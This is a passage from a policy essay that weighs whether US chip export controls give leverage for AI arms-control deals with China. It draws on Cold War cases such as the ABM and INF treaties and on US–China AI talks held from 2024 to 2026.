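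The claim that the controls have already hardened Chinese opposition also applies only to the old controls. Washington imposed new ones in November 2026, and Congress may add more, so opposition may still be hardening. Defenders can use the claim to argue against easing the controls, but it doesn't show that tightening them would cause no further hardening.

### Chinese mistrust before 2022

Defenders also point out that China distrusted arms control long before the chip controls. In 1963 it denounced the treaty that banned most nuclear tests as a way for the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. In 2020 it refused to join nuclear talks between the United States and Russia because its arsenal was much smaller than theirs.

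This history weakens the claim that chip controls caused Chinese distrust, but it gives little support to the argument that the controls provide leverage. China refused nuclear limits in 1963 and 2020 because it was behind and believed the limits would keep it there. Chip controls are meant to keep China behind. If Chinese leaders reason about AI as they did about nuclear weapons, a larger American lead would give them another reason to refuse an agreement, at least until the two countries were closer to equal.

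Beijing is willing to link security talks to other grievances. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the chip controls in Geneva in 2024, but did not raise the controls in the AI talks of September 2026, The Korea Times reported. The controls were still in force then, so they do not always dominate such talks.

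### Whether complaints show that the pressure works

Brands thinks China's complaints are evidence in favor of the controls. Xi repeatedly asked President Biden to ease them. Beijing also began restricting exports of its own critical minerals, which Brands takes as a sign that it understands how powerful such measures are.

These facts show that the controls hurt China, or at least did when Brands wrote in June 2025. They don't show that China would accept limits on AI to get rid of them, since a country can suffer under a blockade and still refuse to surrender. And if complaints show that the pressure works, as Brands argues, then Beijing's near silence about chips at the September 2026 summit suggests that the pressure was working less well by then.

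That silence has other possible explanations. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said afterwards that the American side had excluded security controls from that week's trade talks, so raising them might have seemed pointless. Triolo thinks neither government wanted its public to suspect a concession. Chan thinks China has become more confident in its own chips. Only Chan's explanation would mean a lasting loss of American leverage.

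### What would separate resentment from resolve

A resentful government complains about pressure but would still take a good deal. A resolute one will pay a high price to avoid giving in, and may refuse terms that it would have accepted without the pressure. The two look alike in press statements, but they should behave differently:

- **When Washington tightens the controls.** A resolute government would break off the AI talks or stop honouring earlier agreements. Beijing did neither in the weeks after the November rule. The companies affected have until about mid-February 2027 to get licences, so China may still respond when they start to lose access.
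- **When Washington eases them.** A resentful government would accept the relief. Beijing let in only a small share of the H200s, at a high cost to its own companies. This is the best evidence of resolve so far, but what it shows is a determination to make chips at home, which is compatible with accepting limits on AI.
- **When someone else proposes limits.** If distrust of Washington is the obstacle, China should be more willing to accept the same limits from the United Nations or a group of neutral countries. If it refuses them there too, it probably objects to the limits themselves.
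- **When it receives a specific offer.** Washington could name the chips or machines it would release and the limits it wanted in return. A counter-offer would suggest that the controls give it some leverage, even if the price was too high. An outright refusal would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might doubt that Congress would allow the sale.

The last test would be the most useful, but no US administration seems to have tried it. Researchers may eventually learn more from Chinese archives, as Pauly did from South Africa's, but that would come too late to inform decisions about the controls.

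## Bargaining over weapons programmes in US–Soviet arms control

Several American administrations made the Soviet Union specific offers to trade away nuclear weapons programmes, and people on both sides of the debate over chip export controls draw lessons from those offers. McGuire argues that US–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. One critic of the controls suggests that the two countries signed treaties only once the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

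### Crisis or parity

McGuire's dates are broadly right. In 1963, within a year of the crisis, the two governments set up a hotline between their capitals and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both had agreed in 1959 to keep nuclear explosions out of Antarctica, but they gave up very little by doing so.

The 1963 agreements left each country free to build as many missiles as it liked, and limits on arsenals took another nine years. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025) describes how President Johnson proposed in 1967 that both countries freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defences. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles but catching up, and American officials thought it was ahead in missile defence. Moscow refused and proposed equal, lower numbers of missiles with no limits on defences, which Johnson refused.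 By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal and favoured a freeze, while President Reagan opposed one because it would lock in the Soviet advantage.

By the time Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on their arsenals in May 1972, the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity, according to an official U.S. Department of Defense history. Parity meant that each side's advantage roughly offset the other's. The agreement, SALT I, allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 long-range missile launchers and the United States 1,710. But the American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones about 3,700, according to a White House letter quoted in Kieninger (2016), *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

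Nixon recalled that the United States had a ten-to-one superiority during the Cuban crisis. Its lead in compute today, somewhere between 7 and 12 to 1 before counting rented chips, is closer to that than to its 1.6-to-1 lead in warheads in 1972. If AI followed the same pattern, China might still agree to hotlines or a ban on some dangerous practice despite a large American lead, but it would refuse limits on how much compute it could have. This comparison is rough and rests on two dates, but it supports the critic more than McGuire. However, the United States did something else between 1967 and 1972 that might also explain why Moscow changed its mind.

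### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles to protect American missile and bomber bases from a Soviet attack. Missile defences worried both governments because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Washington threatened to build Safeguard and offered to limit it if Moscow limited its own missile defences.

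In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, both countries agreed not to defend their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could have two sites with up to 100 launchers apiece, a limit they later cut to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States briefly ran a site in North Dakota and closed it because it wasn't worth the cost.

Cooper thinks the American programme helped to produce the treaty. In 1967 the Soviets wouldn't discuss limits on missile defence. Washington then kept working on its own defences and on missiles designed to overwhelm Soviet defences, and Moscow signed the treaty within five years.

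Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that Safeguard deserves the credit. The Senate came within one vote of cutting off its funding in 1969, and the vice president had to break the tie. Soviet leaders probably knew how weak its support was, and they may have had their own doubts about whether missile defence was affordable or would work. Woolf notes that nobody can know how the talks would have gone without Safeguard.

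*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which appear to be talking points for defending the agreements, concede that Congress would never have funded the full Safeguard system. A smaller version with four sites had support mainly as a "bargaining chip", a weapon that a government builds or keeps partly to trade away. Washington therefore gave up something it probably couldn't have built. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, first wanted a limited defence against accidental or small launches, not something to trade away, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Congress's doubts made Safeguard easier to trade, whereas its current attempts to write the chip controls into law are making them harder to trade.

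### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO had no comparable missile there. In December 1979 it agreed to deploy 572 American missiles that could hit Soviet territory, starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate limits on both sides in the meantime. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this type, a proposal known as the zero option.

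The Soviet Union began talks but walked out when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. It agreed to return in January 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

This is the best case for building a weapon in order to trade it away. American officials who had worked on the talks told Cooper in interviews that they thought the deployment had been essential. Cooper notes that Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't explain that decision. Woolf replies that the deployment by itself had only made the Soviets leave, and that the treaty owed at least as much to Gorbachev, who wanted to reform his country and reduce its military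 burden.

Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, include a study of the Soviet side by Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton that supports parts of both accounts. The threat clearly mattered. One of the American missiles, the Pershing II, could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, and Gorbachev told colleagues it was like "a gun pressed to our temple". But several of his concessions went well beyond removing that gun:

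- He stopped insisting that an INF deal also limit Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued that he needed a quick agreement while Reagan was still in office.
- He accepted more intrusive inspections than Washington wanted.
- He gave up the Oka, a new missile that Soviet engineers had tested to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's limit.

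The American missiles probably explain why Moscow was willing to bargain over the SS-20. Gorbachev's hopes of ending the arms race explain much of the speed and generosity of the Soviet concessions that followed. A defender of the chip controls can fairly point out that without the missiles Washington would have had little to offer him in return. But the controls alone cannot make a Chinese leader want to end the AI race.

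The 1979 decision may also have contributed to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that month. According to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, some in Moscow felt after the decision that they had nothing left to lose by invading. Others there had their own reasons for the invasion, so NATO's missiles were at most one influence.

### Programmes that Washington kept

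A government that says it is building something to trade may decide to keep it. The most expensive example was MIRVs, missiles that each carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The United States developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, so they would have been a natural thing to trade once the ABM Treaty limited those defences. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms-control agency, had wanted to ban them since 1969. According to Kieninger, he warned that leaving one kind of weapon unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

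The Pentagon and the White House refused because they thought MIRVs gave the United States a lasting lead. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American advantage in warheads would last for the agreement's five years. The Soviets began to deploy their own MIRVs in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year. Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, so American officials came to fear for the survival of their own missiles. The lead that Nixon and Kissinger had kept disappeared within a few years, and their successors spent decades trying to negotiate limits on the MIRVs both sides had built. Washington may face a similar choice over chips, although Epoch AI expects the American lead in compute to last longer.

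In the 1980s the Reagan administration defended the MX, a large new missile with multiple warheads, as a way to win cuts in the heaviest Soviet missiles. *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, asked whether Reagan would ever trade it. Woolf finds no evidence that he planned to, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 left the missile in place. Cooper counts START as a success for the strategy because the United States made fewer MX missiles than planned and dropped its plan to move them around by rail. Woolf and Cooper disagree mostly about what counts as trading a weapon, since Washington gave up part of the programme and kept the rest.

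The long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar, began more explicitly as a bargaining chip. In 1973 Kissinger urged the Pentagon to keep developing it so he would have something to trade in the next round of talks. The armed forces then found many uses for it and resisted limits, and it became one of the hardest issues in those talks. The resulting SALT II treaty restricted the land- and sea-launched versions only until the end of 1981. Washington did eventually trade the land-based nuclear version, which made up most of NATO's 572 missiles, but kept the air- and sea-launched versions.

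### How a programme gains defenders

Weapons programmes meant as bargaining chips become hard to trade away for three reasons. Contractors hire workers in many congressional districts, whose representatives want to protect those jobs. The armed forces train crews for the weapon and include it in their war plans, so losing it would leave a gap. And officials have to persuade both Congress and the adversary that they really want the weapon, which makes it awkward to say later that the country can do without it. Woolf notes this difficulty in using a weapon both to show firm commitment and as something to give away.

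NATO faced this problem with its missiles from the start. Its governments had decided that they needed the missiles but could not rule out trading all of them away, according to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*. Some of the governments therefore feared a deal for zero missiles, even though they had offered one.

Soviet leaders had similar trouble. An official who had worked on Soviet defence industry policy later told interviewers that a few party secretaries and the defence minister chose the SS-20 without expert advice, under heavy pressure from missile designers and factories. In April 1987, Gorbachev kept his chief of the general staff out of the decisive part of a meeting with the American secretary of state so that he could give up the Oka missile. The defence minister called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German teenager landed a small plane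 beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister.

The chip controls have gained defenders in Congress and among national-security officials. Contractors usually defend a weapons programme, but Nvidia loses sales because of the controls and lobbies to loosen them whether or not China gives anything in return. The companies that gain most are Huawei and its Chinese suppliers, which would lose some of their new customers if Washington lifted the controls. American officials designing an offer would have to expect these companies to oppose it in Beijing, as well as opposition from Congress.

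### What the chip controls have in common with these cases

| | ABM Treaty, 1972 | INF Treaty, 1987 | Chip controls, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Rough parity in long-range missiles | Both sides had missiles in range of important targets, the Soviets more of them | A large American lead in compute |
| Effect of the American programme | To match Soviet missile defences | To close a Soviet lead | To keep or widen an American lead |
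| Checking | Satellites could count launchers | Inspectors could visit missile sites | Governments cannot yet reliably count the other's chips or tell what they compute |
| Offer | Limits on both sides' defences | Limits on both sides, later zero for both | None linked to limits on AI |

The controls don't fully meet any of these conditions. The offer would be the easiest to supply, since Washington could announce one at any time. Verification would take longer to arrange. In the 1970s, each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the ABM Treaty forbade interfering with those satellites. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show how many chips it holds, just as they couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile.

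The difference in balance matters most because it affects what we can conclude from the Cold War cases. Cooper describes a strategy of "arms racing from behind", in which the United States built enough to convince Moscow that it couldn't stay ahead. He wants a nuclear balance between the United States, Russia and China, and warns that pursuing superiority would all but rule out arms control. This is a serious problem for McGuire's plan, because Cooper is one of the strongest defenders of bargaining chips and thinks they work by closing gaps.

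Defenders of maximum pressure have a better precedent in START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993. Russia was poor and weak after the Soviet collapse, and Woolf calls this an unambiguous case of negotiating from strength. After less than a year of talks, Russia agreed to scrap all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including its most powerful weapons. But the treaty never took effect. Russia's parliament delayed approval until 2000 and attached conditions, and Moscow abandoned the treaty in 2002, a day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Washington's overwhelming lead got it very good terms, but Russia did not stick to them once circumstances changed.

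### China's own arms-control record

China has accepted some limits on nuclear weapons and refused others. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, which gave it the same formal status as the United States and let it keep its weapons.

In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate voted against it in 1999. China had carried out about 45 tests by then and the United States more than 1,000.

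China still refuses to negotiate limits on its arsenal. In 2023 a spokesman for its embassy in Washington said the time was not right because China's nuclear strength was "far from being on par" with that of the United States and Russia. By mid-2024 China had more than 600 warheads, according to Pentagon figures that Cooper cites, while the United States had about 3,700 and Russia about 4,400. The United States had about six times as many warheads as China, a slightly smaller advantage than its advantage in compute. The Pentagon expected China to reach rough parity in deployed weapons over the following decade or so.

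McGuire reads this record as bad faith. He notes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. These strategists also blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. He also says China has a poor record of keeping its commitments, though he gives no examples. Since 2020 the US State Department has questioned whether China keeps strictly to the standard of no nuclear explosions.

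Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants AI agreements because American companies would obey them while Chinese ones cheated, and because slowing everyone down helps the country that is behind. They point to German cheating after the First World War and Soviet cheating during the Cold War. Soviet officials did consider hiding the true range of the Oka missile, which was up to 600 kilometres. But the Soviet Union destroyed its Okas, along with the other missiles the INF Treaty covered. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying Russia had developed a banned missile.

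Dodge and Hochberg would deny China chips permanently and sign no agreement, so they have no use for the controls as leverage. Their account also fits the nuclear record poorly, because a government that planned to cheat would have a reason to sign arms limits, but China has refused to discuss them.

The other reading is that China rejects limits that would keep it behind, as it did in 1963 and 2020. The Soviet Union did the same in 1967, and so did Reagan when he opposed a freeze, so Chinese dishonesty isn't needed to explain it. This reading also explains why China joined a treaty that recognised it as a nuclear power but refuses talks that might cap its arsenal at a fraction of America's.

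The test ban is harder to explain this way, because China agreed to stop testing with far less experience than the United States. But China had finished its last series of tests two months before it signed, and its leaders may have decided that they knew enough. The ban also set the same rule for everyone. A similar AI agreement would stop both countries from doing something neither had yet done, such as a training run above a very high limit, without holding China to a lower limit than the United States. China might then sign while still behind, if it thought its existing AI systems were good enough.

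## What the US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 show

The United States and China have made a few agreements on AI that apply the same rule to both countries, as the test ban did, but none limits how powerful either country's AI can become. The two governments discussed AI at five meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. Washington tightened and loosened the chip controls several times over the same period, so the meetings offer a rough test of the leverage argument and the objections to it.

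If the controls give Washington leverage, China should make concessions on AI after Washington tightens the controls, or offer limits on AI in return for relief. If the controls harden Chinese opposition, tightening should stall the talks and easing should help them progress. Both governments may instead react mainly to what AI can do, in which case they would talk more after an alarming new model, regardless of any change in the controls.

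### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first official US–China talks on AI. Xi agreed even though BIS had tightened the chip limits a month earlier.

The talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 went badly and produced no agreement. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The American side raised China's possible misuse of AI, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance*. On the same day, Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, including a quadrupled duty on electric vehicles.

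Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, later gave two explanations for the Chinese attitude. He said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so the risk of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. If suspicion was the main problem, the controls probably made it worse. If Beijing saw little danger, its position matched the case in the worked example where a US lead does most to make an equal deal possible.

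Critics of the controls can cite the Geneva talks as their best evidence, because Chinese officials there tied progress on AI safety to lifting the controls. But this also suggests that the controls gave Washington some leverage, since China indicated that it might move on AI safety in return. The Diplomat's article, published about a week later, suggested such a trade, in which China could import better chips after showing a credible commitment to reducing AI risks. Its author doubted that Washington would agree, because the tariffs suggested motives beyond safety. The Biden administration did not take up the idea, and Sullivan has said that the controls should not be negotiable.

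### Lima, November 2024

Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already pledged this publicly but China had not, so China moved to the American position while the export controls were in force and received no relief from them.

The concession was probably small, since a government may have no plans to let software launch its missiles anyway. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan credits the agreement to years of quiet "Track Two" talks, which are informal meetings between experts from both countries. If he is right, those talks did more than pressure to bring it about. The agreement did not improve relations over chips. Washington issued its next large package of controls the following month, and Beijing retaliated.

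Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it didn't seem interested. For the next eighteen months the two leaders announced nothing new on AI. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in August 2025 and approved the H200 that December. Easing the controls didn't revive talks on AI, but this is weak evidence about China because Washington wasn't trying to hold any.

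### Beijing, May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI, ahead of President Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. US chip export controls were looser than in 2024 because the Commerce Department had begun to license the H200.

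The two governments gave different accounts of the result. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit didn't mention AI. It listed Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm goods and a promise to address shortages of rare earths. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, found the same difference across the whole summit, with Washington promoting deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

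Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details of the talks. He quoted Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who supported the talks because they would help Washington understand China's weaknesses and how to exploit them. That argument is reasonable for an American audience, but it would confirm the suspicion that Sullivan described.

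### Washington, September 2026

The plan for talks survived Chinese protests over the chip rules in June and a new dispute shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, when the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation and threatened sanctions, KPBS reported.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, was there and said nobody raised the export controls in the AI talks. Two years earlier China had tried to link chips to AI safety. According to The Korea Times, Greer also said the American side had taken every national security control "off the table" in that week's trade talks.

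The leaders then agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and on a channel for reporting incidents. The official accounts match closely, apart from the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the two sides agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead and does not mention chips.

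Neither government explained which incidents the arrangement would cover. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The arrangement could still serve as an emergency line to prevent a misunderstanding, for example if an AI system in one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, but it would not stop anyone from building such a system.

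### Shenzhen, November 2026

BIS issued its remote access rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had said the rule ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

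Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking office, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent announced a US–China agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times reported that he described it as a commitment that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human, and said it had "nothing to do with competition".

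The Chinese account is different. In 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the full Chinese-language official summary from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The summary presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions or chips. It also reports that Trump wants more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm goods and energy.

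No written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the White House had published no account of its own by 20 November. The main evidence for the agreement is therefore Bessent's word. The agreement also does not specify what "major" means or how much a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, so that a human would be involved but would not really be deciding.

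The five meetings compare as follows:

| Meeting | State of the chip controls | What China wanted on chips | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tightened seven months earlier | An end to the controls, tied to progress on AI safety | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Little changed since Geneva; tightened a month later | Relief, which Xi regularly raised with Biden | Humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
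| Beijing, May 2026 | Eased in January | Little sign of a demand; Beijing was itself limiting H200 purchases | A plan for government talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Mostly unchanged; Washington refused to trade them | Not raised in the AI talks | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened three days earlier | An end to the new restrictions, through consultation | Humans involved in major military operations, according to Bessent |

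### How well the two accounts fit

The talks failed in Geneva after a tightening of the controls and resumed in Beijing after an easing, which fits the critics' account. Shenzhen doesn't fit it, because the two leaders reached an understanding there even though the Chinese government was angry about a rule only three days old. Both sides had backed human control of AI before the rule came out, so the rule can't have produced that position, though defenders of the controls could claim Shenzhen as a success for pressure. Xi called for AI to stay under human control when he visited the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and Bessent said on 10 November that the new dialogue should help keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

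The new controls may have influenced Beijing in another way. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials blamed the rule on divisions inside the administration and courted Trump to prevent further rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If so, the pressure did change Chinese behaviour. But Beijing offered friendliness and restraint on rare earths because it wanted fewer new controls, and limits on AI were not part of the exchange.

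Other evidence from Shenzhen supports the critics. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably fallen since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing saw Washington fighting internally and didn't know whom to talk to. By her account, American quarrels over how to enforce the controls do as much harm as the controls themselves.

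No public account of the meetings describes either government giving up or gaining chip access in return for a promise about AI, or mentions a US proposal in 2026 to limit AI development. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among US policymakers even for formal talks with China on governing AI. At the September summit Trump was reluctant to add safeguards that might cause the United States to lose its lead, and in Shenzhen he told the other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety, so his position isn't entirely settled. The two accounts are about whether China would accept limits, but the record mostly shows that nobody asked China to accept them.

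A US lead can also give China an argument against going first. Most large American AI companies say they want to build AI that can do any intellectual task, while Beijing says it cares more about using AI throughout the economy. Chinese negotiators could therefore say that only American companies are creating the danger, so only they need to stop. American officials have complained that Beijing used a similar claim to be behind to win easier terms in earlier talks on trade and hacking. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is behind by choice.

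### Whether new AI models explain the talks

Alarm over Mythos explains the resumption of talks in 2026 better than the chip controls do. The largest change that spring was in Washington, where the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI diplomacy for more than a year but looked for an emergency channel within weeks of the model's release. The controls restrict China's access to chips, so they can't explain why US officials became worried about an American model.

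Chinese attitudes seem to have shifted as well. Shanahan told KPBS that Chinese participants in informal talks were now saying that China had not reached parity in some areas, but that AI was too important to leave undiscussed. China has refused to negotiate over its nuclear arsenal until it is closer to parity, but it has been willing to talk about AI while behind. It is unclear whether it would accept limits on AI from that position.

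Chinese commentators say Washington asked for the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). State media commentators have an obvious reason to prefer this account, and it is hard to reconcile with Chinese engineers' reaction to Mythos. Remler says the model impressed many of them "to the point of despair". He adds that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories had been complaining about their lack of compute even before Mythos appeared, and that some have said they may never catch up.

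Remler's account makes it harder to separate alarm from leverage. McGuire predicts that Beijing will bargain once it sees American AI as a grave threat, and Beijing agreed to talks a month after an American company released Mythos, a model that frightened Chinese engineers. If the chip shortage is part of the reason no Chinese company had a similar model, the export controls contributed to that alarm. But Beijing conceded very little as a result. It had already agreed to AI talks in 2023, and the dialogue it accepted in 2026 commits it only to exchange views.

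In the worked example, China accepts an equal deal even when it is somewhat ahead if it fears the race, but not if it sees no extra danger. If models like Mythos convince Chinese leaders that the race is dangerous, an equal deal becomes possible over a much wider range, and the controls are less needed to get one. If the leaders conclude only that American AI is dangerous to China, they have more reason to catch up than to stop.

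Alarm can't explain everything on the list, since the Lima agreement came seventeen months before Mythos. The alarm also doesn't seem to have lasted in a form that would support real limits. In the week before the September summit, American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow down the most advanced work, and KPBS reported that the idea was poorly received in China. That reaction is weak evidence of whether China would accept the same limits from a neutral party, because the proposal came from American companies that were ahead.

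### Why five meetings cannot settle the question

The number of useful observations is smaller than five. Only Geneva and Shenzhen came after a clear tightening with no major change in between, and one failed while the other produced something. Suppose that, if the leverage account is right, a meeting after a tightening has a 60 per cent chance of producing some agreement on AI, and that, if the hardening account is right, the chance is 30 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. The chance of one failure and then one success is:

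- 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the leverage account
- 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under the hardening account

Someone who began by thinking the two accounts equally likely would now give the leverage account a 53 per cent chance. Counting Woodside as well, because Xi agreed to AI talks there a month after the 2023 rules, makes two successes and one failure and raises the figure to 70 per cent. Whether to count Woodside is debatable, and that choice changes the estimate more than the events in Geneva and Shenzhen do.

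Counting the agreements also gives them equal weight, and all of them were easy to make. A theory about whether China would accept a cap on training runs is little help in predicting whether it would promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

The controls and the talks also affect each other. According to CNA, Trump has put off tougher chip limits, and when reporters asked him on 16 November how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." If he holds back controls because a summit is coming, agreements will tend to follow periods of restraint even if the restraint did nothing to produce them. A list of meetings also leaves out any that pressure prevented, which would be the critics' strongest evidence. Sullivan's account suggests that American indifference was the main obstacle in 2025, but he was no longer in government.

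Most importantly, the two governments have never tried the exchange that the leverage argument is about, chip access in return for limits on AI.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By then Congress may have passed the defence bill with the MATCH Act in it. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the Act is probably "a pretty big red line" for China, so if Xi stays away or suspends the new dialogue, that would be better evidence of hardening than anything so far. If he comes and the dialogue continues, the critics' prediction will look weaker, at least for agreements as modest as these. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more confrontational once the new Congress meets in January, with China falling back on its rare earth restrictions.
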